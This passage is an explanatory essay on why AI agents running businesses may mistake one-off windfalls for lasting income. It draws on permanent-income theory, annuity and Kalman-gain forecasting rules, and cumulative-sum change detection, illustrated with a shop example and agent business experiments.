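# Why autonomous AI agents treat one-off gains as lasting income, and what corrects it

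## How an agent comes to forecast its own income

An autonomous AI agent that runs a shop, a company or a budget needs to estimate its future income to plan ahead. It may get that estimate wrong after a windfall. A windfall is a gain in money or other resources that is large compared with the usual flow and will not recur, such as a gift or a single bulk order. An agent that plans as if the windfall will arrive again every week is overextrapolating, which means forecasting that a recent change will last longer or grow further than the evidence warrants. Economists have long studied how households respond to one-off gains, but whether a particular AI agent makes this error has to be tested.

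### Agents and the resources they manage

Each of these agents is built around a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. On its own, a model answers and stops. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, by the AI company Anthropic, defines an agent as a language model that uses tools autonomously in a loop. The model reads its situation, calls a tool (such as a web search or a payment), reads the result and continues.

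The scaffold is the software around the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "scaffolding" for the tools and the code that connects them to the model, which together let an agent plan, remember details and act with much less human help. For an agent with money, the scaffold also includes its instructions and any checks or limits on its spending.

A model works only from what it learned in training and the text it is given. The context window limits how much text it can take in at once, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). A business that runs for months produces far more text than fits, so the scaffold has to drop some of it, summarise it or move it to files. Even text inside the window may have little effect. Anthropic describes "context rot", in which a model recalls text less accurately as the window fills up.

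An agent's resource flow is what it receives and uses over time. Sales are the obvious part, but many agents begin with something closer to a grant. In December 2026 Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by letting them run businesses, published *Make Me a Million-Bench*, a contest in which AI agents devise and run real companies. Faisal's *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (2026) reports that each business started with $1,000, a US bank account, a debit card and a way to take card payments. The Next Web's *Meow Technologies launches the first agentic banking platform for AI agents* describes a service that lets other agents open a bank account themselves. Agents may also receive gifts, refunds and supplier credits.

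Computing is also a resource, and sometimes the largest one an agent uses. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents each had $300 and a computer. Together they used about $2,800 worth of model computing, nearly eight times the $360 they spent on real-world transactions. For agents like these, a batch of free computing credits would be as much of a windfall as a cash gift. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) likewise separates an agent's internal budget, which is what its own reasoning consumes (mainly tokens), from its external budget, which is the money, time and stock that its actions commit.

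### The $1,100 week

Suppose an agent runs an online shop and earns about $100 a week, with a standard deviation of $30, so it earns between $70 and $130 in roughly two weeks out of three. Then one week it receives $1,100. How much should it expect to earn in the 50 weeks it has left to run?

The extra $1,000 puts income more than 33 standard deviations above the usual figure, so ordinary variation cannot explain it, but the amount alone does not show the cause. If the $1,000 was a gift, income will go back to $100 a week, and the agent can expect $5,000 over the remaining 50 weeks. If demand has risen for good, income will stay at about $1,100 a week, and the agent can expect $55,000. Economists would call the extra $1,000 transitory income in the first case and permanent income in the second.

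| Weekly forecast | Forecast for 50 weeks | Error if the money was a gift | Error if demand has risen |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $5,000 | none | $50,000 too low |
| $200 | $10,000 | $5,000 too high | $45,000 too low |
| $600 | $30,000 | $25,000 too high | $25,000 too low |
| $1,100 | $55,000 | $50,000 too high | none |

An agent that raises its weekly forecast by only a tenth of the surprise, from $100 to $200, doubles the income it expects over 50 weeks. In the gift world, it will receive only half of that income.

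Still, expecting more after good news is sometimes right. If demand really has risen, an agent that sticks to $100 a week will underestimate its income by $50,000 and will probably run out of stock. A forecast can also turn out wrong without the forecaster being at fault. Suppose the agent has good grounds to think there is a one in ten chance that demand has risen. Its expected income is then 0.9 × $100 + 0.1 × $1,100, or $200 a week. That figure will be wrong whether or not demand has risen, but it is the correct mean given what the agent knew. A claim that an agent overextrapolates therefore needs a stated benchmark, which is a forecast worked out from the same information by a known rule. A single bad outcome is only weak evidence of overextrapolation.

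### From record to commitment

Any harm from the $1,100 would come through four steps, each of which can fail separately: a record of what came in, a forecast based on the record, a spending plan based on the forecast, and the commitments that put the plan into effect.

**The record.** Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, a survey of the field, define a numerical forecast as a probability distribution over future values given an information set:

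P(next *H* values | *I*)

Here *H* is the number of periods ahead, 50 in the example, and *I* is everything available at the time of the forecast: past values, related figures, and unstructured context such as messages. For the shop, that context might include the payer's message, "a one-time thank-you". With that message in *I*, the forecaster can be nearly certain that the money was a gift. If the scaffold keeps only "week 30: $1,100", a gift looks the same as a rise in demand, and even a perfect forecaster could not tell them apart until more weeks had passed.

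An agent can easily lose such a line. When a long history nears the limit of the context window, a common remedy is compaction, in which the model summarises the history and carries on from the summary. Anthropic warns that overly aggressive compaction can discard details whose importance shows only later, and the reason for a payment may well be one of them. Notes can also omit the reason for a payment. The agent that ran a small shop in Anthropic's office in 2025 had tools for noting its balances and projected cash flow because, Anthropic explains, the full history would have overwhelmed the context window. A balance does not show where the money came from. A saved projection may be worse, because an agent that writes one during the windfall week may later read its own guess as an established fact.

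An agent can also lose its record of past spending. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes an agent with a $21,000 budget that ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a café with a handful of staff. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs, which ran the experiment, suspected that the agent forgot earlier orders once they left its context window.

The agent's record may also be out of date. *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2026) put eleven models in charge of the finances of a simulated lending company for up to 132 months. An agent could get an accurate statement of the company's position only by closing the books, which used up its one action for the month. Two experienced finance professionals used 94% of their actions to close the books, compared with 28% for the model that survived most often and less than 1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4.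 GPT-5.4 reasoned from increasingly outdated figures until it stopped engaging at all. These models date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may do better.

An agent with a complete record of its income can still use a poor rule to forecast from it. Suppose an agent received exactly $100 every week until the latest, when it received $1,100. If it averages the last ten weeks, it forecasts $200 a week. If it averages the last four, it forecasts $350, and if it looks only at the latest week, it forecasts $1,100. All three are run-rate forecasts, which assume that recent income will continue, and they differ only in how many weeks they include.

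Lin and colleagues used a run-rate rule as a baseline for forecasts of resource use. If an agent has used *C* of a resource after *k* of *T* steps, the rule puts the remaining use at (*C* ÷ *k*) × *T* − *C*. In a simulated warehouse, the models' estimates of the storage space they would still need mostly beat the rule. Results for money were mixed, and the rule was often competitive. The models were therefore doing something other than projecting a constant rate, but this gave them no reliable advantage in forecasting money. Xu and colleagues say current evidence does not establish that language models extrapolate numbers more accurately than specialised forecasting models do.

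An agent can hand the calculation to a tool, but that helps only if it gives the tool the right assumptions. The cash-flow tool in the simulation by Han and colleagues based its projection on assumptions the agent supplied. An agent that enters $1,100 as a normal week will get back a projection of $55,000.

The agent's spending plan turns expected income into amounts to spend, and it can be wrong even when the income forecast is sound. The agent might count the $1,000 twice, once in the bank balance and once as future revenue. It might also underestimate its costs. Lin and colleagues tested five models on four tasks, and in all twenty pairings the models underestimated the remaining cost more often than they overestimated it. This finding is about costs, so it does not show that the models would mistake a windfall for lasting income, but both errors make an agent look richer than it is.

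A commitment is a spending decision that binds future periods and is costly to reverse. Suppose the shop's agent commits to renting storage at $300 a week for all 50 weeks. In the gift world, it then falls $200 short every week, and if the $1,100 is all it has, it runs out of money in the sixth week. If it had rented by the week, the same mistaken forecast would have cost it a few hundred dollars.

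Agents already make decisions of this sort. Fortune (2026) reports that the lead agent at a café run by Andon Labs advertised for a barista, interviewed candidates by phone and made job offers. A lease is a longer commitment. Good Morning America describes an AI-run shop that had sold $2,000 worth of goods and had a three-year lease at around $7,500 a month, or some $270,000 in all. Andon Labs signed that lease, not the agent, so it isn't evidence of how the agent forecasts, but it indicates the sums at stake once an agent has the authority to sign. Borrowing is also a commitment, though it looks like good news at first. In the simulation by Han and colleagues, a loan raised the cash balance once and then added interest to every later month, with the principal still to repay.

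### Forecasting errors and spending errors

A bad purchase after a windfall does not by itself show that an agent forecast its income badly. An agent may correctly expect $100 a week from now on and still make a spending error by wasting the $1,000 windfall on stock that nobody wants. Another agent may wrongly expect $1,100 a week for the rest of its life but leave the money in the bank out of caution or inertia, so that its forecasting error has so far cost it nothing. How much of a windfall an agent ought to spend is a separate question with its own benchmark.

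An agent's results alone can make it hard to tell a bad forecast from careless pricing. The office shop at Anthropic suffered its steepest loss after the agent bought a lot of metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. Anthropic attributes the loss to the agent quoting prices without doing any research, but the agent may also have mistaken a burst of demand for a permanent increase. To find out, someone would have had to ask it for a demand forecast before it placed the order.

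There is some evidence that agents don't always act on what they are able to forecast. Lin and colleagues first recorded each model working through a task with no budget limit. They then showed the same model the record up to each step and asked it to estimate a range for the resources it still needed or to declare the task impossible. Stopping at the first "impossible" would have saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens in failed runs, but would have lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. So in many failed runs, the model could have given a useful warning while it was still using tokens. However, nobody asked for a forecast during the run itself, so the result doesn't show that models ignore forecasts they have already made. The forecasts were also poor. With 60% of the budget gone, the models still rated as feasible more than 70% of the runs that went on to fail.

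In the finance simulation, Qwen3.5-397B combined both faults. It formed an optimistic plan at the start without checking the company's records, then reinforced the plan with repeated forecasts. It put off raising money until the cash was nearly gone. Han and colleagues judged its analysis no better than doing nothing. A more accurate forecast might not have saved the company, because the model did little with the forecasts it had.

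### The available evidence

Research that bears on windfalls comes from very different settings. In the cleanest tests, researchers show a language model a series of numbers and ask it what comes next. They know how the series was generated, so they can compute the right answer, but the model has no shop to run or bills to pay, and it usually has no scaffold.

Business simulations come closer to the real task. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, models run a simulated vending business for a year and are scored on their final bank balance. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged about $15,500 over five runs, so a capable agent can stay solvent in this setting. But the final balance reflects everything the agent did, including pricing and purchasing, and it cannot show what income the agent expected in any given week.

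Real businesses are the most lifelike source of evidence but, so far, the least informative about forecasts. Andon Labs reported that each company in the *Make Me a Million* contest made between zero and four sales, too few to form much of an income series, let alone one with a windfall.

A model that overreacts to a jump in a laboratory series may not do so when it runs a shop. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) calls it a strong and unsubstantiated assumption that an agent's behaviour can be inferred from the bare model's answers. An agent differs from the bare model in its inputs, its outputs, how it interacts with its surroundings and how it processes information internally, and the inference requires behaviour to stay the same across all four differences. The paper describes its own case as preliminary and the question as open. A scaffold could make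 the error worse, for instance by losing the payer's note, or remove it by labelling the payment as a gift.

Nobody appears to have published a study that gives a deployed agent a windfall and then measures its income forecast. Such a study could pay each copy of an agent the $1,100, tell only some copies where the money came from, and ask every copy each week what it expects to earn next.

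## How much a windfall should change a spending plan

If the shop's agent knows that the extra $1,000 was a gift, it should keep forecasting income of $100 a week. It can still spend $20 a week more than before by spreading the gift over the remaining 50 weeks. This answer comes from permanent-income theory, which economists developed in the 1950s to explain how households' spending depends on their income. Later work on the theory produced a forecasting rule for an agent that doesn't know where the money came from.

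### Permanent and transitory income

Friedman (1957), in *The Permanent Income Hypothesis*, treated a household's measured income as the sum of a permanent and a transitory component:

*y* = *y*ₚ + *y*ₜ

The permanent component of income, *y*ₚ, reflects whatever the household thinks determines its wealth, such as its property, skills and line of work. Friedman compared it to the expected value of a probability distribution. The transitory component, *y*ₜ, covers what the household would attribute to chance, such as unusually good weather for a farmer. A household plans to spend a fraction *k* of its permanent income, and *k* depends on interest rates, the household's wealth relative to its income, its tastes and its need for reserves.

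Friedman then made the strong assumption that transitory income has no correlation with transitory spending. He raised the objection that someone who receives an unexpected windfall will surely spend at least part of it on "riotous living". He answered that people often use windfalls to buy durable goods, which he preferred to count as saving because they provide services for years. He also pointed out that a windfall isn't purely transitory. An unexpected inheritance adds to a household's wealth, so it raises permanent income somewhat and justifies somewhat higher spending from then on. Only the rest of the inheritance is transitory. If the household had expected the inheritance all along, its permanent income already included it, so its spending should change little when the money arrives, unless it had been unable to borrow against the inheritance.

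The theory also gives a reason not to treat all of a high income as permanent, even when nobody has reported a windfall. People who earn far more than average in a given year probably have both higher permanent income and better luck that year. Friedman showed that, on average, the permanent share of any difference in income equals the share of total income variance that comes from permanent differences. If that share is 80%, someone who earns $10,000 more than average has, on average, $8,000 more in permanent income.

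Friedman deliberately left open how far ahead a household looks, but the life-cycle theory is more definite. *The "life cycle" hypothesis of saving* (Ando and Modigliani, 1963) defines a consumer's resources as current net worth plus current and discounted future earnings over a lifetime. The two theories have largely merged, according to teaching material from Reed College, but the life-cycle theory originally assumed a finite lifetime and Friedman's an indefinite horizon. An agent with 50 weeks left to run is closer to the life-cycle case.

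### The annuity rule

Suppose the agent wants to spend the same extra amount, *a*, at the start of each of its *N* remaining weeks, and its savings earn interest at a rate *r* per week. To spend a dollar *j* weeks from now, it needs to set aside only 1 ÷ (1 + *r*)^*j* dollars today. A windfall *W* therefore pays for the whole plan when

*W* = *a* × [1 + 1/(1 + *r*) + … + 1/(1 + *r*)^(*N* − 1)]

Adding up the series and solving for *a* gives the annuity rule:

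*a* = *W* × *r* ÷ [(1 + *r*) × (1 − (1 + *r*)^(−*N*))]

At zero interest, every term in the series equals 1, so *a* is *W* ÷ *N*. For the shop, that is $1,000 ÷ 50, or $20 a week. Interest makes little difference over 50 weeks. At 0.1% a week, or roughly 5% a year, the agent could spend $20.49 a week. The number of weeks matters much more. At the same interest rate, the agent could spend only about $1 a week if the gift had to last forever.

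Some extra income fades gradually. Persistence, written ρ, is the share of a deviation from the average that remains in the next period. A one-off gift has a persistence of 0. If the $1,000 came from a burst of demand with a weekly persistence of 0.3, the agent could expect another $300 the next week, $90 the week after and so on, for a total of about $1,430. Spread over 50 weeks, that supports about $29 a week in extra spending.

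*The Sensitivity of Consumption to Transitory Income* (Hall and Mishkin, 1980) gives the equivalent figures for households as a marginal propensity to consume, the share of an extra dollar that someone spends within a stated time. At a real interest rate of 5% and with 20 years left to live, a household should spend about 8% of any extra savings each year. If transitory income has a persistence of 0.3 from year to year, the household should spend about 11% of a rise in it within the year. The shop's figure for a gift is 2% a week.

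The timing of the increase matters as well as its size. In the simplest version of the theory, spending follows a random walk, meaning that nobody can predict its next change. *Stochastic Implications of the Life Cycle-Permanent Income Hypothesis* (Hall, 1978) derived this result, and *A Theory of the Consumption Function, With and Without Liquidity Constraints* (Carroll, 2001) explains the reasoning. Someone who wants smooth spending should react to news immediately and fully, because any delayed reaction would mean a predictable jump in spending later. If a donor promised the shop $1,000 ten weeks in advance, the agent should raise its spending when it hears the promise, provided that it trusts the donor and has the cash. It would then spread the money over 60 weeks, at $16.67 a week, and change nothing when the payment arrived.

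Spending evenly over time is best only if each extra dollar spent in the same week does less good than the one before. That is usually true of a household's meals, and it may be true of a shop's advertising. But an agent whose only goal is a high final bank balance, as in the simulated vending business, gains nothing from spending itself. The gift could cover at most $20 a week of new running costs that bring nothing back, but that agent should not take on any such costs.

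### Forecasting without knowing the cause

Hall and Mishkin assumed that families can see the permanent and transitory parts of their income separately. An agent can do the same if it has kept the payer's note, "a one-time thank-you", and it can then leave its income forecast unchanged. If it has only the total, it needs a rule for dividing that total into permanent and transitory parts.

Friedman had estimated permanent income with a weighted average of current and past income, in which older figures count for less. In 1960, the economist John Muth investigated when this average would be the best possible forecast. Lang (1987), in *Herman Wold on Optimal Properties of Exponentially Weighed Forecasts*, sets out Muth's model, in which the logarithm of income is the sum of a constant, a permanent part that drifts as a random walk, and noise that lasts for a single period. The same model in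 dollars is easier to follow:

income this week = permanent part + noise

permanent part next week = permanent part this week + permanent shock

The best forecast in this model corrects itself by a fixed fraction of each surprise:

new forecast = old forecast + *K* × (actual income − old forecast)

The fraction *K* is the gain. It depends only on *q*, the variance of the permanent shocks divided by the variance of the noise. The derivation in *Exponentially weighted estimands and the exponential family* (2025) uses the Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a quantity that can be observed only with noise. Let *P* be the variance of the agent's error about the permanent part before it sees this week's income, with the variance of the noise set to 1. The surprise then has a variance of *P* + 1, and the agent should attribute to the permanent part the share

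*K* = *P* ÷ (*P* + 1)

This is Friedman's reasoning about lucky earners again, applied to one earner over time. Once the agent has used the week's figure, its remaining uncertainty equals *K*, and a further week of drift adds *q*. After many weeks *P* settles at *K* + *q*. Substituting that into the formula for *K* gives *K*² + *qK* − *q* = 0, and the positive solution is

*K* = (√(*q*² + 4*q*) − *q*) ÷ 2

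Suppose the noise in the shop's income has a standard deviation of $30 a week. If the permanent part typically moves by about $3 a week, then *q* = 9 ÷ 900 = 0.01, and *K* is about 0.095. After the $1,100 week, the agent should raise its forecast by $95. If the permanent part typically moves by $30 a week, as much as the noise, then *q* = 1 and *K* is 0.618, so the forecast should rise by $618.

| *q* | Typical weekly drift | Gain *K* | Forecast after the $1,100 week | Forecast after ten more weeks at $100 |
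|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | $3 | 0.095 | $195 | $135 |
| 0.1 | $9 | 0.270 | $370 | $112 |
| 1 | $30 | 0.618 | $718 | $100 |
| 10 | $95 | 0.916 | $1,016 | $100 |

The forecast for next week is also the forecast for every later week, since the permanent part is as likely to drift down as up. Even at *q* = 0.01, the agent expects about $9,760 over the next 50 weeks, compared with $5,000 before the windfall. A big upward revision alone doesn't show overextrapolation, because raising the forecast by $618 is correct if *q* is 1 but more than six times the correct amount if *q* is 0.01.

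A short record makes *q* hard to estimate. Lang's proof implies that the correlation between one week's change in income and the next week's is −1 ÷ (2 + *q*). When income is mostly noise, a rise of $40 is followed by a fall of about $20 on average, and when permanent shocks dominate, there is hardly any reversal. But the correlation is −0.498 for *q* = 0.01 and −0.476 for *q* = 0.1, and an estimate from 100 weeks of data would typically be off by about 0.07, so the agent could not use it to choose between the corresponding gains of 0.095 and 0.270.

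A conventional gain is no substitute for one estimated from the data. In *Conditions for the Optimality of Exponential Smoothing Forecast Procedures*, Ledolter and Box (1976) criticised advice that amounted to choosing a gain between 0.1 and 0.3. They found no support for that range in theory or in the series they had studied, and argued that the data should determine the forecasting model. For daily IBM share prices, the best gain was close to 1, so the best forecast was almost the same as the latest price.

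Another weakness of Muth's rule is that it applies the same gain to a $10 surprise and a $1,000 surprise. With *q* = 0.01, a $1,000 surprise is more than 30 standard deviations from the forecast, so it is practically impossible under the model. An agent that sees one has good reason to doubt the model and to check for a level shift, a lasting change in the average of a series.

### Weekly spending and long commitments

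An agent with the wrong gain may do surprisingly little harm. Suppose it spends exactly its forecast each week, leaves the rest of its money in the bank, and receives $100 in every week after the windfall. Its extra spending is *KW* in the first week, *K*(1 − *K*)*W* in the second, *K*(1 − *K*)²*W* in the third, and so on. The total is

*KW* × [1 + (1 − *K*) + (1 − *K*)² + …] = *KW* ÷ *K* = *W*

The gain *K* cancels out of the total, so for any *K* above 0 and up to 1, the agent eventually spends an extra $1,000, the amount it received. With a gain of 1, it spends the whole gift in the first week and returns to $100 the next. With a gain of 0.618, it spends an extra $618, $236, and $90 in successive weeks. With a gain of 0.095, it spends an extra $95 in the first week and has spent $993 of the gift after 50 weeks. The extra spending never exceeds the gift, so the wrong gain may lead to wasteful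 bursts of buying, but it can't bankrupt the shop by itself.

This result depends on the agent leaving its bank balance alone. Suppose an agent with a gain of 0.095 spends its forecast and also draws an even share of its savings each week. It begins by spending an extra $115. After about 31 weeks it has spent about $80 more than the gift, and it then has to spend slightly less than $100 a week to make up the difference. The agent needs other savings or credit to cover this small gap.

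If the agent signs a 50-week contract for the extra *KW* a week that it expects in the first week, it can't reduce its payments when its forecast later falls. After *n* weeks it has paid *nKW*, which exceeds the windfall once *n* is greater than 1 ÷ *K*. With a gain of 0.095, the windfall runs out in the 11th week, and the full contract costs about $3,760 more than the windfall. With a gain of 0.618, the windfall runs out in the second week, and the shortfall over the full contract is about $29,900. The windfall can cover all 50 weeks only if the extra weekly commitment is at most a fiftieth of it, which is the $20 given by the annuity rule.

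### Extending a trend

Muth's rule uses a surprise to update only the estimated level of income. Other rules also update its estimated growth. The crudest of these extends a straight line through the last two weeks' income. Income rose from $100 to $1,100, so the rule forecasts $2,100 next week, $3,100 the week after, and a total of $1.33 million over 50 weeks.

More careful methods also extend trends. One well-known example is Holt's method, which Charles Holt developed in the 1950s, according to the review *Exponential smoothing*. It keeps one running estimate of the level and another of the growth per period, and updates both after each surprise. Suppose the agent adds 9.5% of the surprise to its level and 1% to its weekly growth. After the $1,100 week, its level is $195 and its expected growth is $10 a week. Its forecast for the next 50 weeks totals about $22,500, more than twice what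 it would be without the growth estimate.

Resetting the spending plan each week no longer fully protects this agent. If it spends its forecast, it has used up the gift by the 12th week. By the 23rd, it has spent about $1,320 extra. It starts to recover the money only then, when its forecast drops below $100. An agent without $320 in reserve would have run out of cash before that point.

A new shop may grow for months, and a forecaster that ignores the growth will be too low every week. Whether to include a trend depends on the particular series, and a wrong choice can make forecasts much less accurate. Brown, a pioneer of smoothing methods, saw short stretches in the IBM share prices that looked like curves, and proposed to forecast by extending them. Ledolter and Box compared his method with a rule that projected roughly the latest price. One day ahead, the mean squared error was 186.81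 for Brown's method and 92.00 for the simpler rule. Three days ahead, it was 378 against 291. These differences don't isolate the effect of extending a trend, because the two methods also differed in how fast they reacted. After a surprise, Brown's method moved its forecast for the next day by only about 30% of the surprise, while the simpler rule moved by nearly all of it. The errors of Brown's method also tended to repeat from one day to the next, with a correlation of 0.71, which suggests that it was slow to catch up with the price.

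### Good reasons to spend a windfall quickly

An agent that spends most of a gift within a few weeks may have forecast its income correctly. The simplest explanation is a short horizon. For a $1,000 gift, the annuity rule allows spending $250 a week when four weeks are left and the full $1,000 when only one is left.

Some windfalls also expire before the agent stops running. If an agent that will run for 50 weeks receives $1,000 in computing credits that lapse after four, it should plan to use them within those four weeks. However, if it would have paid $100 a week for computing anyway, the credits save it $400 in cash, which it can spread over the 50 weeks. The remaining $600 in credits is lost unless the agent uses it before the four weeks end.

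A borrowing limit can also justify a burst of spending. Suppose the shop sells out every Tuesday because the agent can't afford a larger order and nobody will lend it the money. The gift lets the agent place the order it would already have placed with enough money, so its spending jumps even though its demand forecast hasn't changed.

Uncertainty about income has a subtler effect. In the buffer-stock model of saving, which the economists Angus Deaton and Christopher Carroll developed in the 1990s, households are impatient but also afraid of running out of money. They aim for a target level of savings relative to their income, saving when they are below it and spending when they are above it. A windfall makes a household with little cash safer, so it can restrain its spending less. The less cash a household has, the more of the windfall it spends. *Identifying the MPC-Liquidity Gradient in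 High-Quality Data* (Carlsson, D'Amico and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in Swedish tax records.

Carroll simulated such households with a 4% interest rate, income growth of 3% a year, and a 0.5% chance each year of receiving almost no income. On average they held savings worth about five months' income and spent 33% of a windfall within a year. The theory predicts about 4% when income is certain. So a household that spends a third of a windfall in the first year may be acting sensibly.

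Carroll's results depend heavily on impatience, though. When he set income growth to zero, households had less reason to spend ahead of future income. Their average savings rose to more than two years' income, and they spent only about 6% of a windfall. A ban on borrowing changed both spending figures very little. If an agent receives a steady $100 a week and its owner is happy to wait for results, the buffer-stock model gives it little reason to spend a gift quickly, and the risk of a bad month is a reason to save more of it.

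Finally, a business may have better uses for money than a bank account. Hall and Mishkin note that a rational consumer could spend any share of a surprise in income, up to all of it, if the return on savings were high enough. At a return of 100% a week, an agent could spend $500 of the gift at once, and the other $500 would earn another $500 to spend every week from then on. No shop earns that for long, but many can earn more than a bank account pays. If a $1,000 freezer adds $40 a week to profit for 50 weeks, it brings in $2,000, and the agent does better by buying it on the first day than by spending $20 a week. Under Friedman's preferred definition, the purchase counts as saving, even though it empties the bank account.

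The agent should calculate the $40 using the shop's normal sales of $100 a week. If the freezer pays for itself only when the shop takes in $1,100 a week, buying it is a bet that the windfall will recur.

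## Telling a one-off from a lasting change

An agent that doesn't know where its $1,100 came from can still learn a lot from its income over the following weeks. Factory inspectors have a similar problem when a machine makes one bad part, which may be a fluke or a sign that the machine has drifted out of adjustment. The tests statisticians devised for factories also work on a shop's income, with some changes to handle gifts.

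### Four shapes of jump

A single outlier is one unusual week, after which income returns to its old average. A temporary change fades over several weeks. A level shift permanently changes the average. A change of trend changes how much income grows each week, so the gap between income and its old average keeps widening. Level shifts and changes of trend are both regime changes, meaning lasting changes in the process that generates the data.

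Each of these could begin with the same $1,100 week. The shop's income would then continue as follows, leaving out the ordinary variation of about $30 a week.

| Shape | Next three weeks | Total over the next 50 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Single outlier | $100, $100, $100 | $5,000 |
| Temporary change, persistence 0.8 | $900, $740, $612 | $9,000 |
| Level shift | $1,100, $1,100, $1,100 | $55,000 |
| Change of trend, $1,000 more each week | $2,100, $3,100, $4,100 | $1.33 million |

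One more week of income is usually enough to tell an outlier from the other kinds of change. A gain that fades slowly is harder to tell from a level shift. If the extra $1,000 has a persistence of 0.95, the agent should receive about $1,050 the next week, which is less than two standard deviations below the $1,100 it would receive after a level shift. Over 50 weeks, though, the agent would receive about $22,500 if the gain fades and $55,000 if it lasts.

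A trend may also start to change without a visible jump. If weekly income begins to grow from $100 by $20 a week, the first week brings an unremarkable $120, but the next 50 weeks bring a total of $31,500.

### Who paid, and why

The $1,100 figure by itself is weak evidence of whether the jump will last. Under Bayes' rule, the odds of a level shift after the jump equal the odds beforehand multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of such a week if demand has risen divided by its probability if somebody made a gift. If gifts and rises in demand are equally likely to produce a figure near $1,100, the ratio is 1, and the agent can rely only on its past experience. If one in ten earlier jumps lasted, this one also has a one-in-ten chance of lasting.

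The payer's note can have a far more extreme ratio. Suppose the words "a one-time thank-you" come with half of all gifts but with only one in 5,000 rises in demand. The ratio is then 1 to 2,500, and the chance of a level shift falls from one in ten to about one in 22,500.

The list of payments also helps. An extra $1,000 from one buyer could be a gift or a bulk order. If it came from 50 new customers who spent $20 each, more people probably want the goods, but those customers may all have read the same newspaper article and never come back. So the list can rule out a gift more easily than it can rule out a temporary rise in demand.

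### The cumulative-sum test

When the agent has only the weekly totals, the simplest test is the Shewhart chart, which compares each new figure with a fixed limit. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) point out in their survey, *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, that the chart ignores the information in all earlier figures. Ten weeks in a row at $130 would be strong evidence that the shop's average has risen, but none would cross a limit of $190.

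In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed adding the evidence up. His cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, keeps a running total:

new sum = max(0, old sum + income − average − allowance)

The test raises an alarm when the sum passes a chosen level. For the shop, the average could be $100 a week, the allowance $15 and the alarm level $150. An ordinary week then lowers the sum by $15 on average. If the average rises to $130, the sum gains about $15 a week. The sum can't fall below zero, so a long quiet stretch doesn't build up a deficit that would hide a later rise.

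The allowance comes from comparing two hypotheses, an average of $100 and an average of $130. If the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of $30, an income of *x* is more probable under the higher average by a factor whose logarithm is

(30 ÷ 900) × (*x* − 115) = (*x* − 115) ÷ 30

The test keeps a running sum of this quantity multiplied by 30. An allowance of $15 therefore tunes the test to detect a rise of $30, twice the allowance. When the sum reaches $150, the income received since the sum was last zero is *e*⁵, or about 148, times as probable under the higher average as under the old one.

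With a lower alarm level, the test detects a real rise sooner but raises more false alarms. Xie and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated series whose average rises by a tenth of a standard deviation after 500 observations, too little to see by eye. With an alarm level of 2 on the logarithmic scale, the test detected the change 60 observations after it happened. With a level of 1, it would have reacted faster but would have raised a false alarm at observation 112. For the shop, the tradeoff is roughly as follows.

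| Alarm level | Average time to a false alarm | Average time to detect a $30 rise |
|---|---|---|
| $90 | 120 weeks | 6 weeks |
| $150 | 930 weeks | 10 weeks |
| $210 | 7,000 weeks | 14 weeks |

Each extra $60 makes false alarms seven or eight times rarer and adds only about four weeks of delay. In general, when false alarms are rare, the delay grows with the logarithm of the time between them. The delay also depends on how much the new data differ from the old, so a large rise takes far fewer weeks to detect than a small one.

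No other test can do much better under the same conditions. Page studied the average delay for a change present from the first observation. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), an account of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, describes measures that allow the change to come at any time as preferable. In 1971 Lorden took the worst case over all such times and proved that Page's test comes close to the shortest possible delay as false alarms become rare. According to Xie and colleagues, later work proved that a slightly modified version is exactly optimal. These proofs assume that the figures are independent and that their distributions before and after the change are known, and they don't allow for an occasional one-off gift.

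### Limiting the effect of a single week

The $1,100 week adds $985 to the sum and sets off the alarm at once, whatever the money's source. If the money was a gift, the sum then falls by $15 a week and takes 56 weeks to drop below the alarm level. The shop has only 50 weeks left, so the alarm will stay on for all of them unless the agent resets the test.

The agent can prevent this by capping what any one week contributes. If it counts every figure above $190, which is three standard deviations above average, as $190, a single week can add no more than $75.

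| Week | Sum after a gift | Sum after a lasting rise | Sum after a burst with persistence 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $75 | $75 | $75 |
| 2 | $60 | $150 | $150 |
| 3 | $45 | $225 (alarm) | $225 (alarm) |

After a gift, the sum falls to zero in five weeks without setting off the alarm. A lasting rise sets off the alarm in the third week, because in the second the sum only equals the alarm level. The cap therefore delays the agent's response by two weeks, during which it may run short of stock. That delay usually does little harm compared with signing a 50-week contract because of a gift.

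Income in the last column's three weeks is $1,100, $400 and $190, so 91% of the burst has already faded when the alarm goes off. An alarm is evidence that income has left its old average, but not of where it will settle. If the agent averaged the three weeks, it would forecast $563 a week, when the best forecast for the fourth week is $127. After an alarm, the agent needs to check whether the uncapped figures are still falling.

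The case for some kind of cap is strong. Fearnhead and Rigaill (2016) report in *Changepoint Detection in the Presence of Outliers* that many traditional methods infer extra changes just to fit the outliers. Their method caps the penalty for a badly fitting figure instead of the figure itself, and they showed that only methods with a capped penalty can withstand arbitrarily extreme outliers. *Fast Online Changepoint Detection via Functional Pruning CUSUM statistics* (2021) builds the same cap into a test that runs as the data arrive.

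Another approach is to detect one-offs and longer disturbances together, with a separate penalty for each. *Real Time Anomaly Detection And Categorisation* (2020) compared such a method with an ordinary cumulative-sum test on simulated data in which a fifth of the normal points were outliers. The cumulative-sum test raised more false alarms when the outliers came from distributions with more extreme values.

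### Forecasting while the cause is uncertain

The cumulative-sum test gives an alarm or no alarm, but a spending plan needs a forecast. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, described a method that produces one directly. It tracks the run length, the number of periods since the last change. The forecaster never has to settle on one run length, because the method keeps a probability for every possible value. For the shop, each week's update would go like this:

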